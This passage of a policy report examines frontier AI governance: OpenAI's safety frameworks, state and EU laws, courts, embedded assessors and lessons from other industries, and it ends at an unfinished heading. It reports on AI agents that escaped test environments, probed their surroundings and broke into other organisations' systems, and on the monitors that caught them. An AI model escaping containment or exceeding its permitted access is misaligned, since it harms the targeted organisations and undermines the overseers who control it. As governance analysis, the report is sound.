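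The new Preparedness Framework that OpenAI promised on 18 August is the natural place to settle this. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, describes a framework for training safety as still in progress. OpenAI's list of safety publications showed no new Preparedness Framework in early November, and there is no public sign of one as of early December, so the April 2025 version is still the latest. That version committed OpenAI to a review at least once a year, and it predates the agreement that let the SSC halt a release.

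The rules for OpenAI's most dangerous models are scattered across blog posts. The safeguards are easier to drop as a result, though they are no less real. OpenAI could quietly stop following a practice it had described only in a post, but it would have to amend the framework openly to remove a requirement from it.

### Did OpenAI correct itself, or write the rules too late?

There is a good case that the system corrected itself and that OpenAI made real sacrifices in the process. OpenAI gave up two weeks of training on models it planned to sell, delayed its largest run and accepted expensive monitoring. It published the June advice that made its staff look careless, and let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, publish a separate assessment. There is no public record of a court or regulator ordering the training pauses.

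The other reading is that OpenAI wrote the rules only once it needed them. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI improvised Astra's safeguards "at the moment of need" instead of updating the framework first, as planned. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that agents had been probing their surroundings and communicating increasingly often during training, and that this "was not that hidden". OpenAI's review after the incident found the same increase.

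Both readings can be true, and the critics are right about the timing. OpenAI restarted its largest run, cleared Astra for release and had another escape before it published even early guidelines on the evidence needed before such a run. But a company that cared only about appearances could have chosen less disruptive remedies than stopping its most valuable work twice.

The readings differ more in what they predict. If OpenAI has learned to correct itself, it should slow down even when a warning is private and a competitor is close behind. It will not slow down in that situation if it acts mainly after public embarrassment. The Astra slowdown comes closest to supporting the first reading, but it happened under heavy scrutiny. CyberScoop reports that in the same month, 15 state attorneys general demanded more information about the break-in and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.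 The second pause is no better as a test, because OpenAI announced it within hours of disclosing other incidents.

### Anthropic, Meta and the limits of one case

Similar incidents at other developers might help separate the effect of an accident from that of publicity. Anthropic has admitted that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations, according to TechSpot. A Meta model also entered another organisation's systems. Meta blamed an outside tester's faulty setup, according to an article republished by the office of Rep. Lieu, a member of Congress.

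Neither company announced a training pause in response. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. This was a bold claim, given that Anthropic had had an incident of its own. Anthropic's pauses came only in November, as part of Amodei's proposals for the whole industry.

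Anthropic and Meta may have taken their incidents just as seriously. According to Not For Private Gain, their models had accidentally been left without proper isolation, while OpenAI's found a way out. A better check of the test setup may be enough to fix the first problem, but not the second. Still, a developer can't put all the blame on an outside tester, because it chooses who tests its models and on what terms.

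The cases are too few and too different to show how often accidents lead to lasting reform. OpenAI's experience counts against the common argument that a developer cannot stop unless others do too. It stopped some of its most important training for two weeks, and Astra was still available to customers by the autumn, though a six-month pause could turn out very differently.

In July, OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents were back on the internet, while in the September escape it took 15 minutes. The two escapes were not alike, so the monitors may explain only part of the difference. Detection still seems to have improved a great deal within two months, but OpenAI's ability to act on an alert lagged behind.

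Whether the improvement lasts will depend on less visible decisions. The monitoring uses a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers, so it will be an obvious target for savings once memories of the break-in fade. A manager in a hurry will find it much harder to cut if the new framework makes it compulsory and requires the SSC's consent to weaken it.

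## What laws, courts and outside inspectors require

OpenAI's managers chose to pay for the monitoring they added after the Hugging Face break-in, and they could decide to stop. A law could require them to continue, but the laws now in force mostly require a frontier developer to write down how it manages severe risks, follow what it has written and report serious accidents. None of them requires a company to have an internal body that can stop a release. Since August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market, and to fine one that refuses.

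### What the statutes require inside a company

| Law | Applies from | Main duties inside the company | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework, report on risks from internal use, give staff an anonymous channel for warnings | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | $1 million for a first violation |
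| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks; the Code of Practice adds assigned responsibilities and resources | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The California Legislature's *SB 53* applies most fully to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations. They must write, implement and publish a company-wide "frontier AI framework". It must describe how the developer uses risk assessments when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house, and which internal governance practices ensure that staff follow the procedures. The developer chooses those practices, so a framework that leaves every decision to the chief executive could comply. The only duty tied to each model is a report at release that summarises its risk assessments.

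Large developers must update the framework every year and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk (ZwillGen, 2025). By default, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. Officials therefore learn something about internal use, the stage outsiders know least about, but the public doesn't because the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

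Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The definition is narrow, and most of it requires death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer's models could therefore break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did in July, and the developer might still be able to argue that it had nothing to report.

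SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who warn the state, federal authorities or their own managers about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must let staff report anonymously and must brief officers and directors on the reports every quarter. Directors could then learn of problems that management had kept from them. But the strongest protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. An engineer on a product team who notices something alarming may have to rely on general whistleblower law. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by people who help AI whistleblowers, argues that recent firings at OpenAI expose the danger of self-policing. But a firing alone doesn't establish retaliation, and retaliation cases are hard to win because employers can usually give another reason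 for the firing.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The act resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office could add detail without waiting for the legislature, and this power may matter more than anything the act now requires. Illinois has since enacted SB 315. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes outside auditors' access to a developer's non-public information as becoming a legal obligation. Neither California nor New York requires such access.

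The European rules come closest to prescribing an organisation chart. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that sign this chapter commit to assigning responsibility for four jobs: overseeing the risk at board level, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that the arrangement works. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a template based on the chapter, which has separate headings for responsibilities, resources and a "healthy risk culture" (METR, 2025).

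Unusually, the people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power, which a company could hardly claim of an oversight committee without staff. But a developer has some freedom to choose who does the oversight. OpenAI gave it to the board of its Irish subsidiary, and it is unclear what those directors could do about a training run in California.

### Enforcement, and the threat of a federal override

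As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known penalty under SB 53, or fine on a frontier developer under the AI Act's general-purpose rules. This is weak evidence of leniency, because California has had enforcement powers for 11 months and the European Commission for four. California's attorney general sued over the Hugging Face incident under older, broader laws instead of SB 53, perhaps partly because SB 53 defines an incident narrowly.

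The penalties also differ in size. A developer with worldwide revenue of $10 billion could face a European fine of $300 million, 300 times the Californian maximum for one violation. A Californian penalty would do more damage through publicity and the findings of an investigation than through the fine itself.

The federal government could override the state laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that tells agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot itself overturn a state law, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. As of early December, Congress was not known to have passed an act overriding the frontier safety laws.

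OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes a federal law that would adopt the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois statutes, add yearly independent audits, and override state laws on the same risks. Developers would get one set of rules, which is a reasonable thing to want. During negotiations, however, Congress could keep the override and weaken the duties that were supposed to come with it, and the states could then no longer fill the gap.

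### Why an enforceable promise may be a smaller one

SB 53 lets the state enforce a company's own framework, which gives the company a reason to put less in it.

Suppose a developer is considering a promise to have outside experts test every model for three weeks before release. It expects to break the promise for one release in ten, and expects the regulator to detect half of these breaches. If the penalty is $1 million, the expected cost is $50,000 per release (0.1 × 0.5 × $1 million), which is trivial. If the penalty is $300 million, the expected cost is $15 million. The larger penalty gives the developer a much stronger reason to keep the promise, but also a much stronger reason not to make it in the first place.

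There is some evidence of this at OpenAI. In February 2026 the Midas Project argued that the release of GPT-5.3-Codex had broken both California's SB 53 and OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. In May OpenAI published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, and designated it as its framework under the law. The new document contains no equivalent of the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt development when a model reaches the Critical level without adequate safeguards. Anthropic had made a similar separation in December 2025, days before SB 53 took effect, when it published a compliance framework for the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

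Companies might also write a separate legal framework for convenience, even if they had no wish to promise less, because the laws use their own definitions and a company may have to follow several. OpenAI's legal framework covers disasters that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, a lower threshold than in its voluntary framework. The law seems to have widened the range of harms OpenAI must consider, while the company's most demanding promises about what it will do have stayed outside the legal framework.

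Those promises can still have legal consequences. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company could therefore be liable for a voluntary promise it never intended to keep, though probably not for one it made sincerely and later dropped.

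Legislators can avoid the problem by setting the minimum themselves. If the statute required three weeks of outside testing, the company would gain nothing by leaving it out of the framework. But a fixed minimum is rigid, and three weeks may be far too long for one model and far too short for the next.

### What courts can do

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware directors have a duty to monitor the company's most serious risks. This is known as the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings such risks to the board, and must not knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice cream maker after contaminated products killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for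 discussing food safety, although it was "mission critical" for a company that made only food.

By the same reasoning, a frontier developer's board with no way of hearing about dangerous models would be exposed to shareholder lawsuits. But shareholders would have to show bad faith, not just poor judgement. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC), so it would be difficult for them to claim that the company had no system at all. If nobody told the committee about the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in, its members may even be legally safer than if they had known and done nothing. The duty gives a board a strong reason to create a reporting channel, but much less reason to make sure that people use it to report bad news.

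Shareholder suits may be more useful for the information they uncover. A Delaware shareholder with a credible suspicion of wrongdoing can demand to inspect board records. The state narrowed this right in March 2025, mostly to formal documents such as minutes, but minutes would still show whether a board discussed a risky release. Anthropic's listing in November gave this right to anyone who buys a share and can show credible grounds for suspecting wrongdoing.

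Charity law is stronger but applies only to OpenAI, whose controlling shareholder is a nonprofit. A court can remove a charity's directors or stop them from misusing its assets. In 2002 Pennsylvania's attorney general obtained a court order blocking the charitable trust that controlled Hershey, the chocolate company, from selling it, and the trust abandoned the sale. A similar case could arise if the OpenAI Foundation tried to give up its special shares, but the attorney general of California or Delaware would have to bring it. Voters elect both, and a successor with other priorities could enforce the 2025 agreements less strictly or settle a pending suit on lenient terms.

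In the newest and most ambitious case, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings about the threat to humanity, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*.

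California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time and other resources to counter the practice it is challenging, so the plaintiffs may be able to sue. The law allows injunctions, but a judge would be asked to halt a whole industry over harm that is mostly in the future, and a complete stop seems very unlikely. The suit could more plausibly lead to a narrower order or bring out evidence, and such evidence was the main public benefit of Musk's failed suit against OpenAI. An awkward side effect is that company lawyers will recommend fewer warnings if a chief executive's frank warning can become evidence against the company.

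### Embedded assessors

Embedded assessors are supposed to see what happens inside a developer at the time, whereas litigation usually reveals it years later. In September 2026 the heads of several frontier developers promised these assessors access like an employee's. Companies also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) notes, but neither the promise nor the accord is a statute.

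Anthropic has so far gone further. Six researchers from METR have company laptops, office space and tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

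OpenAI's four assessors have narrower assignments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the interpretability company Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the access is not comparable to an employee's.

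| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What can the assessors see? | Much of what Anthropic's own risk staff see | A few models, at least one of them internal, plus selected tests and records |
| Who pays? | METR takes no payment but uses free computing | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| Who controls the report? | METR, but Anthropic can redact certain categories of information | Transluce, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay unpublished |
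| What if they disagree? | METR can say publicly whether a redaction was justified | Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives, then to the SSC |

Critics think OpenAI has broken its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (MPR News, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of partners but concludes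 that it doesn't meet Altman's September commitment. That seems right, since Transluce itself says its own access doesn't meet it.

The first substantial results came from METR's work at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October, and they held some 15 interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

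METR also disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic published nothing so direct about those models, so someone who read only the company's report would not have known how close the judgment was.

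### Independence against access

An assessor needs the company's cooperation to see anything important, and the company attaches conditions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redactions did not suppress an unwelcome finding, since METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust. Deeper access makes this worse, because more of what the assessor learns is secret.

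OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators have improved within a few months. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR said it had changed nothing important, but warned readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight. Under the newer agreement, according to Apollo's summary of its terms, OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo still can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

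Financial ties are the more familiar threat to independence. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, demands that assessors have no other significant business with the company and accept no reward that depends on their findings. METR and Transluce appear to meet these conditions. Goodfire may not, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its work and, according to a press report that Mowshowitz relays, OpenAI considered buying it for over $5 billion. Accenture may not either, because it announced a large commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, although a firm of its size hardly depends on one partner.

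Even an unpaid assessor has a reason to stay on good terms with the company it assesses. OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff members and decides on every request for more access, and a research group whose reputation depends on privileged access has a lot to lose from a quarrel. Transluce's best protection is that it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. A company that refused everything would look bad to anyone who read the list, but few people read such appendices.

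OpenAI's SSC is to receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take concerns to the committee directly. This may be the most valuable clause for OpenAI's internal governance, though the public may never see it in action. It gives the committee a source of information other than management, if its members read the reports and ask about them.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends a far more permanent arrangement than a six-week one, with continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising an alarm. Anthropic compares its own arrangement to the examiners that regulators station in the largest banks. Unlike those banks, however, Anthropic and OpenAI can dismiss their assessors, unless a law like the one Amodei has proposed makes them compulsory.

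### Government testing before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already tests some models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. It can't require a company to submit a model or to wait for the results. The administration's request that OpenAI stagger the release of GPT-5.6 shows that officials can still influence a launch. A company that depends on the government for contracts, permits and export decisions will think carefully before refusing an informal request.

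OpenAI's June proposal would make CAISI's tests compulsory for the most capable models. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the company could release the model anyway. This would give the government about as much power as an advisory committee inside the company, except that its findings would be public. That matters because a chief executive who ignored a published warning would have to answer for it after an accident. But an agency short of staff could miss its deadlines and lose even this role in the busiest months, when several developers release models at once.

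Others have proposed giving the government a veto over deployment. A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would bar companies from deploying advanced models until they had complied with a testing programme at the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would also study further options, including nationalisation. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence. Such a programme might put officials in charge of safety decisions, but its purpose was to win a race, and officials under that pressure could overrule cautious scientists just as company executives can.

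### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The sharpest conflict so far between a frontier developer and the US government was over how the government could use a model. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on the right to use it for any lawful purpose.

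In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to end Anthropic's contract and declare the company a supply chain risk. He also threatened to force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation, which is meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

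Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, suspended the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In another interim ruling in April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered a separate challenge.

The dispute shows that a developer can refuse the government and survive, since Anthropic raised about $117 billion from investors nine months later. The dispute shows less about who inside the company can refuse. Dario Amodei defended the decision in public, and there is no known sign that the Trust or the board had to push him. If he had wanted to accept the Pentagon's terms, it is far from clear that anyone would have stopped him.

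It also shows that one company's refusal has limited effect when a competitor is willing to supply something similar. The government never had to carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. If only one developer had a model the military considered essential, officials would have a much stronger reason to try to compel that developer to supply it, and a court might be more reluctant to question their judgment on national security.

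Almost everything the federal government has done to govern frontier AI rests on executive decisions, which a new president can reverse quickly. President Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make developers report large training runs and safety test results. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. After the 2028 election, a new president could also end CAISI's voluntary testing, the Pentagon's contract terms, the White House Accord and the order against state AI laws. State statutes would survive a change of president, but Congress could override them. Washington has less influence over European rules, but the EU can loosen them too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

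A federal policy may last only four years, so a developer has little reason to reorganise itself around one. It has more reason to create a body that can deal with whichever officials hold power, and that body will normally answer to management.

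## What happened to similar safeguards in other industries

The oversight bodies at AI developers are only a few years old. Some of their counterparts in other industries have existed for decades, long enough to go through serious disputes and accidents.

### Foundations that own companies

In northern Europe, especially Denmark, many founders have left their companies to industrial foundations, which are nonprofits with no owners whose main task is usually to preserve the company. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the brewer for well over a century, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 77% of the votes in the drug maker.

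Foundation-owned companies tend to survive longer than other companies. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, followed 394 foundation-owned Danish firms from 2003 to 2012. About 1.5% of them closed or disappeared in a merger, compared with 2.8% of other firms. They also borrowed less, with equity funding an average of 52% of their assets, compared with 42% at other firms. The foundation-owned firms were much larger, but the gap in closures remained when the researchers compared only large firms. It disappeared when they compared foundation-owned firms with family firms, so having a patient owner may matter more than having a nonprofit one. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* (2015) makes the stronger claim that foundation-owned companies survive five times longer than others. Founders probably choose sturdy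 companies to leave to a foundation, which would explain some of that difference.

Foundation control doesn't seem to cost investors much either. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, Schröder and Thomsen (2025) studied 296 listed companies from 2001 to 2020, 97 of them foundation-controlled. Those 97 performed at least as well as similar companies, though research on German firms has found slightly weaker results. Schröder and Thomsen don't claim that the foundations caused the good performance. Industrial foundations helped pay for both projects. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) acknowledged this for the Danish one after publication, in *Corrigendum*.

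None of this shows that a foundation will give up profit for the public's sake. Novo Nordisk's foundation pays for medical research out of the company's earnings, so its mission and the investors' interests mostly coincide. Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that OpenAI is different, because its nonprofit's mission may require the business to refuse lucrative work. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has shown that it will use its power. In October 2025 the chair and six other independent directors announced they would leave after disagreeing with the foundation about how much to change the board. But that dispute was over how to revive a struggling business, and the foundation wasn't asking the company to accept lower profits.

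Schröder and Thomsen found that unlisted foundation-owned companies invested more and were more profitable than listed ones, which is directly relevant to OpenAI's plan to list its shares. They suspect that outside shareholders' demands for quick earnings explain the difference.

### Ben & Jerry's, where the mission did conflict with profit

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. Nine of the 11 directors chose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled the finances.

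The arrangement worked for about 20 years, at least out of public view. The directors say they persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont. In July 2021, they decided to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Several American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and in 2022 Unilever handed the Israeli business permanently to the local licensee, who kept selling in the West Bank.

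Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. It is hard to dispute that the directors' actions backfired. The harm to investors is less certain, because the fall of almost $10 billion in Unilever's market value that Fried and Reiter cite coincided with disappointing financial results. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes they discuss.

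Later events are more worrying for anyone who relies on such a board. Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, which in late 2025 changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting time already served. The limit removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the owner's two appointees. Magnum accuses Mittal of abusive behaviour, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal is suing for defamation and says the companies vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights.

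The directors sued, with little success so far. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth in August 2026. He ruled that the merger agreement gave them no right to sue on the company's behalf over the appointment and removal of directors, though they may still challenge the new eligibility rules. *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the brand's charitable foundation, which depends on the owner's money, warned in July that it might not be able to keep operating. Magnum said it was committed to funding the foundation.

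Ben & Jerry's, like OpenAI and Anthropic, gave people whom investors did not choose a say over a profitable product. The main difference is that Ben & Jerry's owner kept control of the chief executive, the money and, in practice, the rules on who could serve on the board. OpenAI's Foundation appoints the whole board of the business and has its own wealth, and two attorneys general can enforce its rights. Anthropic's Trust elects four directors, which is also more than Ben & Jerry's board could do, but no public official has a comparable duty to defend the Trust.

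Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's present directors will provoke a similar crisis soon. New people have replaced most of those who dismissed Altman, and engineers could take any project the directors blocked to a competitor. That should reassure investors, but it also gives the directors a reason not to block anything.

### Health insurers that stopped being nonprofits

Charities have also given up control in exchange for money, as OpenAI's nonprofit would have done under the December 2024 plan. Blue Cross and Blue Shield health insurers were all nonprofits until 1994, when their national association began to let members operate for profit. Blue Cross of California had already moved most of its business into a for-profit company, WellPoint. State regulators insisted that the public receive the value of the charity, and in 1996 two new health foundations got about $3 billion.

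Maryland's insurance commissioner went further in 2003 and refused to let the insurer CareFirst convert to a for-profit company and sell itself to WellPoint. He objected to the price and to the bonuses its executives would have received. CareFirst is still a nonprofit.

The economist Leemore Dafny later studied conversions in 11 states and found that premiums rose where the converting insurer had a large market share. So the foundations' grants did not fully make up for the public's losses, at least for people paying those premiums.

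OpenAI's nonprofit did better than California's by this standard, since it kept control as well as a large stake. In both cases the outcome depended on officials willing to say no. But Maryland's commissioner could judge the price of a familiar kind of business, and the state kept regulating insurance afterwards. Nobody knows what control over a frontier developer is worth, and regulation of its products has barely begun.

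### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales have explained how a company can lose its non-financial aims even when most of its shareholders support them. They call this amoral drift.

Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 if it avoids some harm to the public and $110 if it doesn't. A buyer who cares only about money offers $105 a share. Someone with 100 shares would gain $500 by selling. She might happily give up the $500 to prevent the harm, but with a million shares outstanding, her decision almost certainly won't affect the result. Each shareholder reasons the same way, the buyer takes over, and the company drops its restraint. Directors who feel bound to get the best price will make the takeover easier, and fear of a bid may lead managers to drop the restraint before anyone makes one.

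*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Fried and Reiter, it concludes that the drift may be inevitable, partly because employees paid in shares will care more about profit than about the mission.

| Developer | What stops a buyer from taking over? | How can pressure for profit still get in? |
|---|---|---|
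| OpenAI | The Foundation's power to appoint directors | New investors, and employees who own shares |
| Anthropic | The founders' special share and the Trust | Computing bills, suppliers' contracts, and employees who own shares |
| Google DeepMind | Page and Brin's votes, if they act together | Alphabet's managers, who fear losing customers |
| Meta | Zuckerberg's votes | Zuckerberg's own plans |
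| xAI | Musk's votes | Musk's own plans, and computing bills |

All five structures block the takeover in Hart and Zingales's example. But at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, they protect whatever the founders want, which may not include restraint. The founders of Ben & Jerry's also controlled their company, through shares with extra votes, and could probably have refused Unilever's offer, but they sold.

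Blocking takeovers also does not reduce competition for customers. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and no buyer or shareholder is known to have forced it to. The company said it was worried about what its competitors would do, which would have worried it even if its founders had owned every share.

### How companies under founder control age

Investors have become more willing to buy shares that leave founders in charge. In 2025, 41% of companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter reported by Lichtenberg. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points.

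The finance researchers Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that companies with several share classes start out with higher valuations than similar companies with a single class, but lose that advantage within about six to nine years. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, examined 157 listings of companies with several share classes. Seven or more years after going public, companies whose founders had permanent control traded at a marked discount to those whose founders' control expired on a set date.

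A likely reason is that a founder's talents suit a young company better than a mature one, and nobody can replace a founder who no longer suits the company. Alphabet, listed for 22 years, and Meta, listed for 14, are large exceptions to the averages. Both are among the most valuable companies in the world.

These studies are hard to apply to AI safety because they measure share prices, so a founder who delayed a dangerous model would look like a failure in the data. Newspapers are a closer comparison, because some families kept control of the votes partly to protect their journalism. In June 1971, two days after the Washington Post Company first sold shares to the public, Katharine Graham approved publication of the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. She controlled the company's votes, and the company could have lost its television licences if it had been prosecuted.

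Google, Meta and xAI still lack an example like Graham's decision to publish. But the *Post* stood to gain a reputation for independence by publishing, while a developer that holds back a model may get no credit because the public never sees the accident it avoided.

### What Boeing's board did not discuss

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, and killed 346 people. Boeing had begun work on the aircraft in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. According to the law firm Kramer Levin, the board focused on market share when it approved the plan and did not discuss how the changes would affect safety. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety.

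Shareholders sued the directors for failing to monitor the company's central risk. In September 2021 a Delaware judge dismissed the claims against individual executives (Fortune, 2021) but let most of the case go ahead. The judge found that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warning signs between the first crash and the second (The D&O Diary, 2021). The parties settled for $237.5 million before trial (JD Supra), so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Insurers paid the settlement, not the directors.

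Boeing had changed its structure by then. In August 2019 the board set up a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee, and the company soon created a safety organisation that reported partly to the committee. Engineers throughout Boeing began to report to the chief engineer instead of the heads of the business units. This gave the board a source of information other than the managers responsible for sales and deadlines.

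Boeing's board had a safety committee, but more than four years after its creation, directors' questions about safety had not reliably changed work on the factory floor. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back four bolts. The next month, an expert review ordered by Congress found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its staff on safety culture. The committee may have prevented other accidents that nobody heard about.

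Frontier developers share Boeing's basic problem of a part-time board that depends on management for technical information while competitors press ahead. Boeing's regulator had let company employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft, and AI developers similarly judge their own models. The main differences are that AI developers move faster and face less outside oversight. An airliner takes years to design, a regulator must approve it, and public investigators examine every crash. An AI developer may release several models in a year without anyone's approval, so a committee that meets every few months would see a much smaller share of the work it oversees.

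### Why nuclear operators police one another

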